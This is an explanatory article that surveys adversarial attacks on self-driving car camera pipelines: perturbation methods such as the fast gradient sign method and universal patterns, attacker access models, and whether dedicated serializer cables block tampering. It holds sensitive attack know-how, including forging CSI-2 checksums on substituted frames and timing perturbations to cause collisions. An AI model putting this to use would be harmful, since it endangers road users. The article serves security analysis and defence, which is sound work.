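# Adversarial attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars: what access an attacker needs, and what wired cameras and remote hacking change

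## How a camera image becomes a driving command

An adversarial attack on a self-driving car deliberately changes the images its cameras deliver, to make its software misread the road. Someone might put stickers on a stop sign, point a laser into a lens, or rewrite the pixels after the camera has recorded them. The software, called the driving model, is one or more neural networks that turn camera images into detected objects, a planned path or steering commands. Researchers found in 2013 that small, carefully computed changes to an image can make such networks give a wrong answer, and they have since shown the effect on road signs, lane markings and simulated driving systems.

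One practical objection to adversarial attacks on car cameras is that the cameras are wired straight to the car's computer, often by cables that carry nothing else, so an attacker can't remotely send an altered image over them. Judging that objection requires some knowledge of how the car turns a camera image into a driving command.

The effect of a false image also depends on the car's sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras on a current Tesla. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13, plus six radars and four lidar units, which measure distance with laser pulses. Tesla's robotaxis drive on cameras alone, so their software gets nearly all its information about the road from camera images.

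### From the road to the driving computer

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trace the path of a single frame, or one image in a camera's video stream. Light from the scene passes through one or more lenses and lands on the image sensor, a grid of up to millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements register only brightness, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. The common Bayer pattern has one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of four pixels, but car sensors often use variants with some clear filters.

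A readout circuit then turns the brightness measurements into numbers. Many sensors do this line by line (a "rolling shutter"), so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments, and an attacker can exploit this with a rapidly flickering light. The sensor chip usually also does some processing, such as correcting defective pixels or merging several exposures so that a low sun does not wash out the rest of the image.

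The sensor sends the result in CSI-2, the standard format for passing pixel data to a processor. For longer distances, such as from a bumper to a computer in the cabin, car makers often add a serializer link, a dedicated high-speed cable with a converter chip at each end. Some cameras instead use in-vehicle Ethernet, a packet network.

At the far end, an image signal processor fills in the missing colours at each pixel, reduces the number of bits per pixel, suppresses noise, and crops or scales the picture to the size the software needs. Software at the end of the chain can also adjust the sensor's exposure, so a manipulated frame may affect how the camera takes the next one.

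These steps can hinder or help an attacker. If a pattern enters the image before it reaches the image processor, the filtering and resizing can weaken it. Kühr and colleagues cite a defence that relies on this by running the raw image through different processing pipelines. They also cite attacks that hide a pattern in a large image so that it appears only after the processor shrinks the image.

### From pixels to steering and brakes

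The older design for the rest of the chain is modular. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence: a perception module detects and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts where they will be over the next several seconds, a planner draws a safe trajectory, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the planner has no pedestrian to avoid, but an engineer can at least trace the error to the perception module by inspecting the data passed between modules.

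The interfaces in this arrangement are brittle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may score well on detection while optimizing something only weakly related to good planning. End-to-end systems avoid this by training the whole chain together for the final driving task. Tesla moved to such a design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules in that version.

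Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many of the systems it describes still keep an internal bird's-eye map or a list of objects, which is trained to serve the plan. The driving models in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma, have not relied on lane lines since 2021, according to the release post *openpilot 0.11*. The network still outputs lane lines and road edges, but only for display. An attack might therefore change the steering while the lines on the screen look normal, or distort the lines without affecting the steering.

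*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) observes that most attack studies have targeted a single module, such as an object detector or a lane detector. Fooling a detector is some evidence that an attacker could misdirect a car, but the error must still pass through the planner and controller to affect the car's driving, and an end-to-end model may not use the detector's output at all.

The last step is usually conventional software, even when the planning is not. In openpilot, a control loop running 100 times a second translates the desired path and acceleration into messages that the particular make of car accepts. Some designs also add a check. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an NVIDIA system that runs a classical rule-based stack beside the end-to-end model and switches to the rule-based stack when the model's confidence drops. An attacker would therefore have to fool both stacks or make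 the model err with high confidence.

Tesla's system runs 36 cycles a second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. At 108 km/h, a car covers about 83 centimetres in that time. An attacker who wants to compute a new change for every frame therefore has less than 28 milliseconds for each. Altering a single frame may not achieve much, because openpilot's driving policy uses ten frames of history, covering two seconds at five frames a second.

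### The other computers in the car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), for parts such as the engine, brakes, airbags and windows. The driving computer is the ECU that receives the camera streams and runs the driving model, and it is usually among the most powerful.

A car's electronic control units (ECUs) exchange short control messages over a shared network, the CAN bus. Every unit on a bus receives every message, and when two units transmit at once, the message with the higher priority goes first. Classic CAN has no built-in way to verify who sent a message, and it carries at most 1 megabit per second. A 5-megapixel camera at 36 frames per second produces about 1.4 gigabits per second even at one byte per pixel, more than a thousand times that limit. Camera images therefore travel on separate links, while the resulting steering and braking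 commands commonly go out over CAN.

Cars generally have several internal networks, connected by a gateway, an ECU that filters the traffic between them. For example, the gateway can let the entertainment system receive the car's speed without letting it send messages to the brakes. How well the gateway filters matters once an attacker has remotely broken into one of the connected units.

The effect of an attack also depends on whether a person is supervising the car. The engineering body SAE grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, which is driver assistance, the human is responsible and must supervise, even if the car does nearly all the driving, as in the "supervised" products that several manufacturers planned to sell from 2026. At level 4 and above, which is driverless operation, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. A supervising driver may catch an error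 caused by an attack. But at 108 km/h the car travels 30 metres in the one second a driver might need to react, and a sudden swerve can be over in less time than that.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Without one, the claim that a car can be attacked means very little.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers' goals by what the attack damages. Blinding a camera so that the software gets no usable image is an attack on availability. Making the software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign is an attack on integrity, as are most of the attacks that matter here. NIST's third goal, stealing private information, plays little part. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong result, such as a swerve to the left, and untargeted if any wrong result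 will do. Untargeted attacks are easier, and may still be dangerous on a motorway.

Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access. An attacker with physical access can manipulate objects in the scene or interfere with exposed sensors. Remote access means manipulating signals or communicated data, and privileged access means changing software, stored data or the model itself. They do not assume that one attacker has all three. Physical access includes both standing beside a road with a projector and taking the trim off a parked car, although the second requires time alone with the vehicle.

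An attacker's resources are equipment, expertise and opportunity. Kühr and colleagues rate all three, following the automotive security standard ISO 21434. They measure opportunity by distance, which ranges from under 10 centimetres to 100 metres, with a separate category for remote attacks. Distance is a reasonable measure for a laser attack, but for a device that someone has to install inside the car, the minutes needed to install it probably matter more.

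Knowledge needs a longer explanation, because it determines how an attacker can compute the change to the image in the first place.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often a small one, computed to make a model give a wrong output. If *x* is the original frame, written as a long list of pixel values, and *δ* is the list of changes, the model receives

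x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound *ε* is the most that any one value may change. Sahu and colleagues used bounds of 4 and 8. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 8 lets each value change by about 3 percent of the range, which a person would probably not notice. But an attack can change every value at once, each in the direction that does the most harm. A perturbation therefore does much more harm than random noise of the same size, whose small changes mostly cancel out.

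To find *δ*, the attacker chooses a measure of the model's error and searches for the permitted change that makes the error largest. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can use calculus to compute how the error responds to each pixel value. The attacker then shifts every value in the direction that increases the error, in one step or many small ones, and brings the result back within the bound after each step.

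A black-box attack doesn't require the model's parameters. If the attacker can submit images to the model and see its outputs, they can develop a perturbation through repeated queries. Otherwise, they can compute one on a substitute model, and it will often transfer to the real one. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For example, the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

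White-box attacks typically work best, but *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls them severely constrained in real deployment because they assume the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. This objection applies more to a manufacturer's secret model than to open-source software like openpilot. Gupta and Passerone also note that once someone has extracted a model, attackers can use it against many vehicles.

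Sahu and colleagues tested black-box attacks on complete end-to-end systems. They ran two published driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacker could not query the models or see their parameters. One of the three attacks was a bounded perturbation that filled the image with ghost objects. The other two imitated the blur and the coloured stripes that sound waves and electromagnetic interference can cause in a camera. The score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light). In the worst case the score fell by 99 percent, even though the attacks affected only the cameras. Attacking only some of the frames was enough to cause catastrophic failures.

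So an attacker who can already change the images does not seem to need inside knowledge of the model. The experiment provides less evidence about how an attacker would gain that access, because the simulation supplied the camera images directly. It also paused at every step until the driving software had responded, so it did not test whether an attacker could keep up with a moving car. An attacker can reduce the time pressure by computing a "universal" perturbation in advance, which NIST describes as a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images.

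The bound *ε* is also more a research convention than a limit on real attackers. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who controls the digital stream could replace the whole frame, and needs to keep the change small only if a person or a detection program might be checking.

### Four places to falsify an image

An attacker can insert a false image at four points between the scene and the driving command. These points differ in what the attacker needs access to and in how much of the camera's own processing the change must survive.

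| Where | Example | What the change still passes through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the scene | Stickers on a sign, an image projected onto the road | Lens, sensor, link, image processor |
| At the camera | A laser into the lens, sound that disturbs the image stabilizer | Some or all of the sensor, then link and image processor |
| On the link | A device that rewrites pixel data between camera and computer | Image processor |
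| Inside the computer | Malicious software that alters frames in memory | Little or nothing |

An attacker on the link is a man-in-the-middle, someone between sender and receiver who can read and alter the data passing between them. The objection about wired cameras applies mostly to this third route. It does not directly apply to the first two, where the false image enters before the cable, or to the fourth, where it enters after the cable.

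Research has covered the four places very unevenly. Of the 38 attacks that Kühr and colleagues rated, 32 start in the physical world (the scene or the camera), five in the software and only one on the link. The link may be hard to attack, or few people may have tried, and we can't tell which from the count alone. For each place, we need to work out how close an attacker must get, what they must know, what they must bring and how long they need.

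## What altering the camera feed requires of an attacker

Most studies of digital attacks on driving models look at the same kind of attack: the attacker adds an adversarial perturbation to the frames after the camera has recorded them and before the model processes them. It is easy to study on an ordinary computer. Researchers take recorded road images, alter the pixel values and compare the model's outputs. To do the same thing to a moving car, an attacker has to meet four requirements:

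- Read the frames, or at least know roughly what they will show.
- Write frames, which means replacing the camera's images with altered ones. Sending extra frames alongside the real ones isn't enough, because the model would still receive the originals.
- Know the driving model, or have a good enough approximation of it to compute a misleading change.
- Finish before the next frame arrives.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that openpilot's model takes in 20 frames a second, which leaves an attacker only 50 milliseconds to read each frame, compute the change and write the altered frame. If the attacker's program runs on the driving computer, it also competes with the driving model for the processor.

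Much of the research comes from general computer vision, where the input is often a single photograph and there is no such deadline. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, 68 of them mainly about attacks. Of those 68, 49 belong to general computer vision and only 19 deal specifically with autonomous systems.

### Computing a change for every frame

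The quickest common way to compute a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here *L* measures the model's error on frame *x* when the right answer is *y*. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the error grows as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative, so the method raises a pixel value by *ε* if that increases the error and lowers it by *ε* otherwise. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

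A little algebra explains why such a crude step works. For a small change *δ*, the error is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value *i*. If no δᵢ may exceed *ε*, the sum is largest when every δᵢ has the same sign as its gᵢ, and the error then rises by ε · Σ|gᵢ|. Each pixel value contributes very little, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and all the contributions add up. If all the gᵢ were the same size, a random change would typically shift the error by a factor of about 390 less (the square root of 150,528).

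A steering model outputs a number, so the attacker maximizes the difference between the model's outputs on the altered and original frames. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) shows a frame on which changing each pixel value by at most 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, moved the predicted steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees.

The approximation holds only close to the original frame, because the gradient changes as the pixels change. Iterative methods therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They usually find a stronger perturbation, but every step requires another forward and backward pass.

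In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues applied a slow, thorough iterative method to steering. They used 33,608 images from a driving competition run by the online school Udacity, each paired with the steering angle at that moment. They trained two networks to sort the images into "left", "straight" and "right". The smaller network, called Epoch, had 25 million parameters and was right 90 percent of the time. The larger one, based on an NVIDIA design, had 467 million and was right 86 percent.

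The attack looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong direction. The researchers tried both wrong directions on each of 300 images, and with no limit on the size of the change, all 600 attempts succeeded. For the Epoch network, a total change of 0.82 was enough for every attempt to succeed. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image of 128 by 128 pixels, a total of 0.82 is about one level out of 255 per pixel value, which is too small to see.

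The figure for the NVIDIA-style network was 121, and Chernikova and colleagues suggest that its greater complexity made it more robust. That comparison is doubtful because, on the same scale, 121 would mean changing every pixel value by more than half its range, yet they describe the altered images as very similar to the originals. The two figures may use different scales.

They also used 100 images to attack a version of the Epoch network that predicts the angle itself. The squared error grew by a factor of only 2.4 for the median image, but by more than 20 for a tenth of the images and by as much as 69 for one. In the example they print, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

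This attack assumes that the attacker knows the whole model. Computing one altered image took about 5 seconds for the Epoch network and 25 for the other, or 100 and 500 frame intervals at 20 frames a second. Current hardware would be faster, but a car at 108 km/h covers 150 metres in 5 seconds, and by then the image is useless. To deliver the image, Chernikova and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one or more ECUs and forges the camera's messages over the CAN bus. But that bus does not carry the camera's video, so the attacker has no images to replace there. The results show that the networks are fragile, but not how an attacker could get altered images to them.

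Zhou and colleagues addressed the time limit in their attack on openpilot's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Their perturbation made the model overestimate that distance, so the system accelerated towards the other car. They first cut a standard iterative method to five steps per frame. This version failed to cause a collision in 46.6 percent of 1,000 simulated runs, which they attributed mainly to the small number of steps.

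Their own method saved time by changing only pixels on the car ahead and by starting each frame with the previous frame's perturbation, moved and resized to follow the car. The search could then continue over many frames instead of restarting 20 times a second. The method caused a collision in all 1,000 runs, while random pixel changes caused one in 0.7 percent.

The attacker also had to choose when to start. When Zhou and colleagues started the same perturbation method at random times, only 3.5 percent of runs ended in a collision, because accelerating is harmless when the road ahead is clear. So even an attacker who can compute quickly needs to monitor the camera feed. The 100 percent success rate came from runs without safety measures. It fell to 48.7 percent in runs with a simulated driver, limits on the commands, and automatic emergency braking that used its own untouched camera.

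They then tried the attack on a 2020 Lexus running openpilot on an add-on device. At a set speed of 45 km/h, the car approached a mock-up made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear attached. It kept its distance without the attack but hit the mock-up when attacked. This is good evidence that someone can meet the time limit on real hardware, but the test didn't involve breaking into the camera feed, since the researchers controlled the software on their own device.

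Another way to save time during an attack is to train a second network beforehand to produce the perturbations. Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model*, a page about work that Hyung-Jin Yoon and colleagues published in 2023, points out that ordinary methods learn nothing from one frame that would help with the next. Yoon and colleagues' system does learn from earlier frames, and it also determines when its perturbations are good enough to use. It ran in real time in simulations and on a small drone in an office.

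### One change for many frames

A universal perturbation removes nearly all of the computing from the drive. The attacker collects frames x₁ to x_N in advance and searches for a single *δ* that causes a large error on most of them:

choose δ to maximize Σₙ error(xₙ + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

During the attack, the attacker only has to add the stored numbers to each frame and keep the results within the valid range. That takes one addition per pixel value and should fit easily into 50 milliseconds.

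Zhang and colleagues tested this on three end-to-end models, using 14 video clips of 15 to 66 frames each. For each clip they computed one perturbation meant to make the model both steer right and speed up. On simulated footage, the average steering error was 29.2 degrees for one model and 25.6 for another, with speed errors of 22 and 20 km/h. The third model, tested on real footage, had errors of 3.5 degrees and 11 km/h. They suggest that it was less affected because it also used images of motion between frames, which the attack did not change.

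The single perturbation did better than perturbations computed separately for each image. The one-step per-image method averaged about 1 degree of steering error on all three models, and an iterative one reached 16.6, 13.3 and 2.7 degrees. The best perturbation for any one image is always at least as good as the universal one, because an attacker could choose the universal one for that image. The result therefore probably reflects a more thorough search by Zhang and colleagues, who had no time limit.

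Their perturbations are also universal only in a narrow sense. They computed each one from the same clip they tested it on, so an attacker would need that footage before the car drove the road. A pattern for an unknown road would have to work on a much wider range of images, and would probably be weaker or more visible. The test was also offline, so the model's wrong outputs did not steer the car or affect the frames that followed.

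Sahu and colleagues note that closed-loop testing of end-to-end driving systems under attack is still rare. Their simulator tests, in which the car responded, fill part of this gap.

An attacker can also add a universal pattern later in the system. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes malware that inserts the pattern at the accelerator, the chip that runs the neural network. Defences that inspect the image where it enters the system would then receive a clean image. The paper demonstrates the attack in a joint simulation of software and chip, not in a car. The camera cable would not protect against this attack, but the attacker would already need malicious code in a very privileged part of the computer.

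### Attacking without the model's parameters

All the methods so far use the gradient, so the attacker needs the model's parameters or a substitute for them. A transfer attack uses a substitute, which can be any network for the same task that the attacker has trained or downloaded.

The approximation above helps explain why this can work. Suppose the substitute's gradient has the right sign for only 55 percent of the pixel values, and all values matter equally. The 55 percent that push the error up outweigh the 45 percent that push it down, leaving a tenth of the full effect. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, that is still nearly 40 times the typical effect of random noise. The attack does become weaker and less reliable. A transferred perturbation is especially likely to fail when the attacker wants one particular result, such as a left turn at a particular moment.

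In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) are sceptical of this method. They cite earlier work in which transferred perturbations often did worse than simple image manipulations that use no gradients. They conclude that keeping a model's architecture secret is the best protection until better defences exist, though they acknowledge that this is security by obscurity.

Their point about simple manipulations doesn't help the defender much, however. If crude changes work better than transferred ones, an attacker who can write frames may not need a model to compute the changes. Sahu and colleagues' black-box tests are consistent with this, since imitated blur and coloured stripes were among the changes that ruined the driving.

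Another option is to query the real model. Gupta and Passerone describe two kinds of attack that do this. In score-based attacks, the attacker sees the model's confidence and uses many queries to estimate which changes help. In decision-based attacks, the attacker sees only the final answer. Both take far too many queries to run between two frames, so an attacker would have to do the work beforehand on a copy of the model. Marchiori and colleagues consider this a real obstacle, because the attacker must own the target vehicle's recognition model. Zhou and colleagues consider it manageable, because the attacker can buy or rent a car with the same software and reverse-engineer it, or read the code if it is open source. This takes considerable effort, but one copy can be used for every car that runs the same version.

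An attacker can also combine these methods. *TOG* attacks object detectors and can make objects vanish, make nonexistent ones appear or change their labels. The attacker can compute its universal version offline and transfer it to an unknown detector, which *TOG* (2020) says takes "almost zero" computing time during the attack. Such an attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or much computing time, and hardly needs to read the frames, but must still be able to write them.

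### Tests on small vehicles

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026), Nguyen, Lee and Husain compared several of these attacks on two small research robots. Their published measurements come from one robot, the Yahboom X3. Its camera recorded 30 frames a second, and a neural network picked the point on the track to steer towards. They ran 10 trials of each attack, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack in each trial.

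They assumed that the attacker had already broken in, knew the model completely and could change data anywhere in the robot's software. The table gives their averages, with steering deviation in the robot's own steering units.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Loss of frame rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| One-step gradient method | 0.272 | 24% | 21% |
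| Iterative gradient method | 0.419 | 3,360% | 69% |
| Random noise added to frames | 0.196 | 8% | 1% |
| Frames replaced by a synthetic road image | 0.342 | 9% | 1% |
| Model's output overwritten | 0.723 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | 25% | 75% |

The iterative method clearly exceeded the time limit. Even when Nguyen and colleagues applied it to only every third frame, the robot's frame rate fell by more than two thirds. Such an attack is easy to notice, and it works partly by taking computing time away from the driving software. The one-step method needed much less computation but still reduced the frame rate by a fifth.

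Replacing the frame with a synthetic road image changed the steering more than the one-step method did. It took almost no computation and required no knowledge of the model. Anyone who saw the image would easily tell it was fake, but in a driverless car, quite possibly nobody is looking.

The gradient attacks were not subtle either. Their stated bound was 1 on the network's internal scale, or nearly 60 levels out of 255, compared with bounds of 4 and 8 in Sahu and colleagues' tests. The largest deviation in the table, from overwriting the output, is also the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.23 to 1.22 because results varied so much between trials.

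Delaying and dropping frames to simulate attacks that flood a network hardly affected the steering. But the robot moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second. At the higher speed it travels 7 centimetres between frames, while a car at 108 km/h travels a metre, so stale images would matter much more on a motorway. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, and they caution that the results may not apply to larger vehicles with several kinds of sensor.

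They added the gradient perturbations just before the network, after the software had cropped, shrunk and rescaled the image. Their man-in-the-middle attacks on the input also ran as software on the robot, without anyone cutting into a camera cable. An attacker on the link between camera and computer would need a perturbation that survives the later image processing, and would have to know or guess what that processing is.

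### How hard it is to reach the feed

Published judgements on whether an attacker can write frames at all seem to contradict each other. Marchiori and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks on automated driving and sorted what they need into four requirements:

- Model parameters: the attacker can compute gradients on the real model. Marchiori and colleagues call this often unrealistic, because manufacturers guard their models.
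- Model output: the attacker can query the model and see its answers.
- Direct input: the attacker can change the images between the camera and the model.
- Physical implementation: the attacker can put the change into the scene, for instance as a printed patch, and must then know where the car will drive.

No single attack needs all four. Physical implementation, for example, avoids the need for direct input. The list does not include time, although manipulating sensor data in real time is described elsewhere in the paper as a substantial challenge.

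Marchiori and colleagues consider direct input realistic only if the attacker controls the car's internal network as a man-in-the-middle, which they say depends on fundamental weaknesses in the vehicle bus. They call the need to physically access the car and tamper with its sensor hardware "a great barrier".

Gupta and Passerone sound much less reassured, writing that many man-in-the-middle attacks, along with attacks that disguise or alter objects in the scene, can require only low to medium capability. Their examples of such capability are line-of-sight access, spoofed signals and "access to exposed communication interfaces".

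Neither judgement rests on a measurement, and neither team tried to get into a particular car's camera link. Marchiori and colleagues' paper is a work in progress based on the literature, and Gupta and Passerone's is a survey. The attacker also starts from a different position in each paper. Marchiori and colleagues consider someone outside the vehicle who has yet to reach the hardware, while Gupta and Passerone's rating applies once an interface is exposed. Which starting position applies depends on how the camera's images travel.

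An attacker who wants to alter images on a serializer link, which is a dedicated cable, generally has to get at the cable itself or one of its ends. That requirement is better described as a great barrier than as low capability. Some of the electronics involved might require only low capability, but the whole job also requires time alone with the car.

In-vehicle Ethernet is closer to what Gupta and Passerone describe. An attacker who controls a device on the same network doesn't have to touch the camera if the receiver accepts frames without checking their origin. But their rating leaves out the work of taking over that device. A low rating seems right for the small robots that Nguyen and colleagues used, which had the default security settings of a university laboratory.

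CAN keeps appearing in threat models, though it doesn't belong in the comparison. Four years after Chernikova and colleagues made the assumption, Zhou and colleagues still listed the CAN bus, along with Ethernet, among the channels through which a wireless device might read and send image data. They also allowed for computing the perturbation on a remote server. If a method needs a new perturbation for every frame, the image data would have to leave the car and the perturbation come back within the same 50 milliseconds, which would be difficult over a mobile connection.

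Their own attack used malicious software in the driver-assistance system. They class an attacker who can install it as strong, and note that the same malware could affect a whole fleet. The difficulty depends on how well the driving computer keeps out foreign code. Neither the great barrier nor the low-to-medium rating applies, because the attacker doesn't tamper with a sensor or intercept a cable.

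## Dedicated camera cables and what they prevent

A serializer link connects one camera to one computer. An intruder who takes over a car's entertainment system controls a computer that isn't connected to this cable, so they have no obvious way to get an altered image to the driving model. The claim that wired cameras make the attack impractical is strong for that kind of intruder, but much weaker for someone who can reach the cable, the camera or the driving computer.

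### From the sensor to the driving computer

The image sensor sends its pixels in CSI-2 format, one row at a time. Each row forms a packet with an error-checking code, and short packets mark the start and end of the frame. CSI-2 suits short distances inside a device. According to *GMSL2 vs. FPD-Link III*, a guide from the camera maker The Imaging Source, CSI-2 connections are typically no longer than 30 centimetres, while the cable from a car's outside cameras to its central computer usually runs 3 to 10 metres.

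A serializer chip beside the sensor bridges that distance. It takes the CSI-2 data, which arrives on several parallel lanes, and merges it into one very fast stream of bits. Texas Instruments (2022) published a reference design for such a camera, with an 8.3-megapixel sensor, the serializer and a power chip on a circuit board 20 millimetres square. The board's only connection to the rest of the car is a coaxial cable, which has a central conductor inside a tubular outer one. The cable carries:

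- Video, from the camera to the computer. The serializer in this design runs at 4.16 Gbit/s. At 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, a sensor of this size would produce about 3 Gbit/s.
- Power, from the computer's end to the camera. A filter on the camera board separates the steady supply current from the rapidly changing data signal.
- Control messages, in both directions. The computer uses this slower channel to configure the sensor, and doesn't have to wait for a pause in the video.

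A deserializer chip at the other end converts the stream back into CSI-2, the same format the processor would get from a sensor a few centimetres away.

Two widely used families of serializer link are GMSL, which Maxim Integrated developed and Analog Devices now sells, and FPD-Link, from Texas Instruments. A-PHY is a newer standard from the MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind CSI-2. The figures below for FPD-Link III and for the length of GMSL2 cables come from The Imaging Source. The other data rates come from Analog Devices' *Upgrading GMSL2 to GMSL3* and *GMSL3 Channel Specification*, and from the MIPI Alliance's *MIPI A-PHY*.

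| Link | Video towards the computer | Longest cable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GMSL2 | 6 Gbit/s | 15 m |
| GMSL3 | 12 Gbit/s | Depends on signal loss |
| FPD-Link III | Up to about 4 Gbit/s | 15 m |
| A-PHY | 2 to 32 Gbit/s, depending on version and setting | 15 m |

These links save power by carrying far more data from the camera than to it. GMSL3 carries 64 times as much from the camera (12 Gbit/s) as to it (187.5 Mbit/s). An Ethernet link usually keeps both directions fully active, as an article from All About Circuits points out, even though a camera receives very little data. Car makers therefore have good reasons to use dedicated cables even without considering attackers, and the protection is largely a side effect.

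The links are also very common. Harrell (2026), in *OpenGMSL*, counts more than 30 car makers using GMSL and over a billion GMSL links on the road, though some of these connect displays instead of cameras. Harrell works for Analog Devices, which has a commercial interest in the figure, but the technology is almost certainly widespread.

### Why another ECU can't send an image

Any ECU on a CAN bus can send messages to all the others. On a switched network, each device has an address, and a switch forwards packets to the address the sender put on them. A gateway or security check may stop an intruder on either kind of network, but the intruder starts with a physical path to other devices and a way to direct data along it.

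A serializer link gives an ECU elsewhere in the car no address to send a false frame to and no path on which to insert it. The cable has only one possible source of video, so the pixels don't need a network address. The computer identifies the camera by the input where the image arrives.

A dedicated camera cable has an advantage over a gateway because its protection doesn't depend on software or configuration. An intruder who finds a mistake in the gateway may be able to send messages to the brakes. The entertainment system has no wire to the camera input, and an intruder can't add one by exploiting its software.

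Bandwidth is the other common argument. Take a fairly small frame of 1936 × 1216 pixels, with one byte per pixel:

1936 × 1216 × 8 bits ≈ 18.8 Mbit

At 20 frames a second, that makes 377 Mbit/s. A classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, so one frame would fill 294,272 messages. Each message has 64 bits of data and at least 47 more for its identifier, error checking and spacing:

294,272 × 111 bits ≈ 32.7 Mbit

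At CAN's top speed of 1 Mbit/s, sending one camera frame would take about 33 seconds, even if no other ECU sent anything. In that time, the camera would record more than 650 new frames. CAN FD and CAN XL, the newer versions of the bus, are faster and allow longer messages but are still far too slow. The table ignores overhead for every link except classic CAN, so the other times are slightly too short.

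| Link | Top data rate | Time to send one frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic CAN | 1 Mbit/s | 33 seconds |
| CAN FD | 8 Mbit/s | 2.4 seconds |
| CAN XL | 20 Mbit/s | 0.9 seconds |
| FPD-Link III | 4 Gbit/s | 5 milliseconds |
| GMSL3 | 12 Gbit/s | 1.6 milliseconds |

Only the serializer links finish within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

CAN's low bandwidth matters less than the fact that the driving computer doesn't read camera images from CAN, which would still be true if CAN were a thousand times faster. Low bandwidth mainly rules out streaming images over CAN as a substitute for the missing path. But an intruder who already had malicious software on the driving computer wouldn't need to stream images. They could send a universal perturbation once, over about half a minute, and the software could add the stored pattern to every frame.

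An intruder elsewhere in the car lacks a path to the camera's images only if the cable is dedicated, which isn't true of every layout. A-PHY allows a daisy chain, in which one device passes on the data of the next. MIPI Alliance also presents the latest version of A-PHY as a response to zonal designs, in which a local computer typically serves one area of the car. That version can carry a 1-gigabit Ethernet control channel beside the video. If a device with its own software sits between the camera and the driving computer, an intruder who takes over that device may be able to alter the images as they pass. Other ECUs still can't reach the camera input directly, but anyone who relies on the cable for security needs to know every device connected along it.

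### Substituting another source for the camera

Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, points out that ordinary CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates its pixel data. If someone with physical access to the link inserts hardware into the data path and sends correctly formatted video, the receiving device will accept it as the output of its own camera. Adapters that convert an ordinary video signal to CSI-2 are sold openly, so this doesn't require custom electronics. Jang is mainly concerned with people who feed fake footage into phones and cameras to obtain a genuine digital signature for it.

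In a car, the attacker would also have to deal with the serializer link, but for a long time that added little security. Lachner and Völker (2020) wrote in *What makes an effective protection concept* that camera connections other than Ethernet had few or no protections comparable to Ethernet's. They explained that this matters so much in a driverless car because later stages of processing can't reliably stop an attack once the attacker has manipulated the sensor data. Standards for authenticating camera data now exist, but they help only in cars that use them.

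The error-checking codes in CSI-2 detect transmission errors but don't authenticate the data. The sensor sends a row of pixels *m* with a 16-bit code *c(m)*. The receiver recalculates the code from the pixels that arrive and rejects the data if the two codes differ. Badly garbled data would pass by chance only about once in 65,536 times. But the formula for *c* is public and uses no secret, so an attacker who changes the row to *m′* can calculate *c(m′)* and send that too, and the altered row will pass every time.

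A message authentication code looks similar but also depends on a secret key *k*:

tag = MAC(k, m)

Without *k*, the attacker can't calculate the right tag for *m′*. The reliability figures that manufacturers publish describe accidental noise, not tampering. Analog Devices expects a GMSL3 link with error correction to get at most one bit wrong in 10³⁰, but a false image can also arrive over that link without any bit errors.

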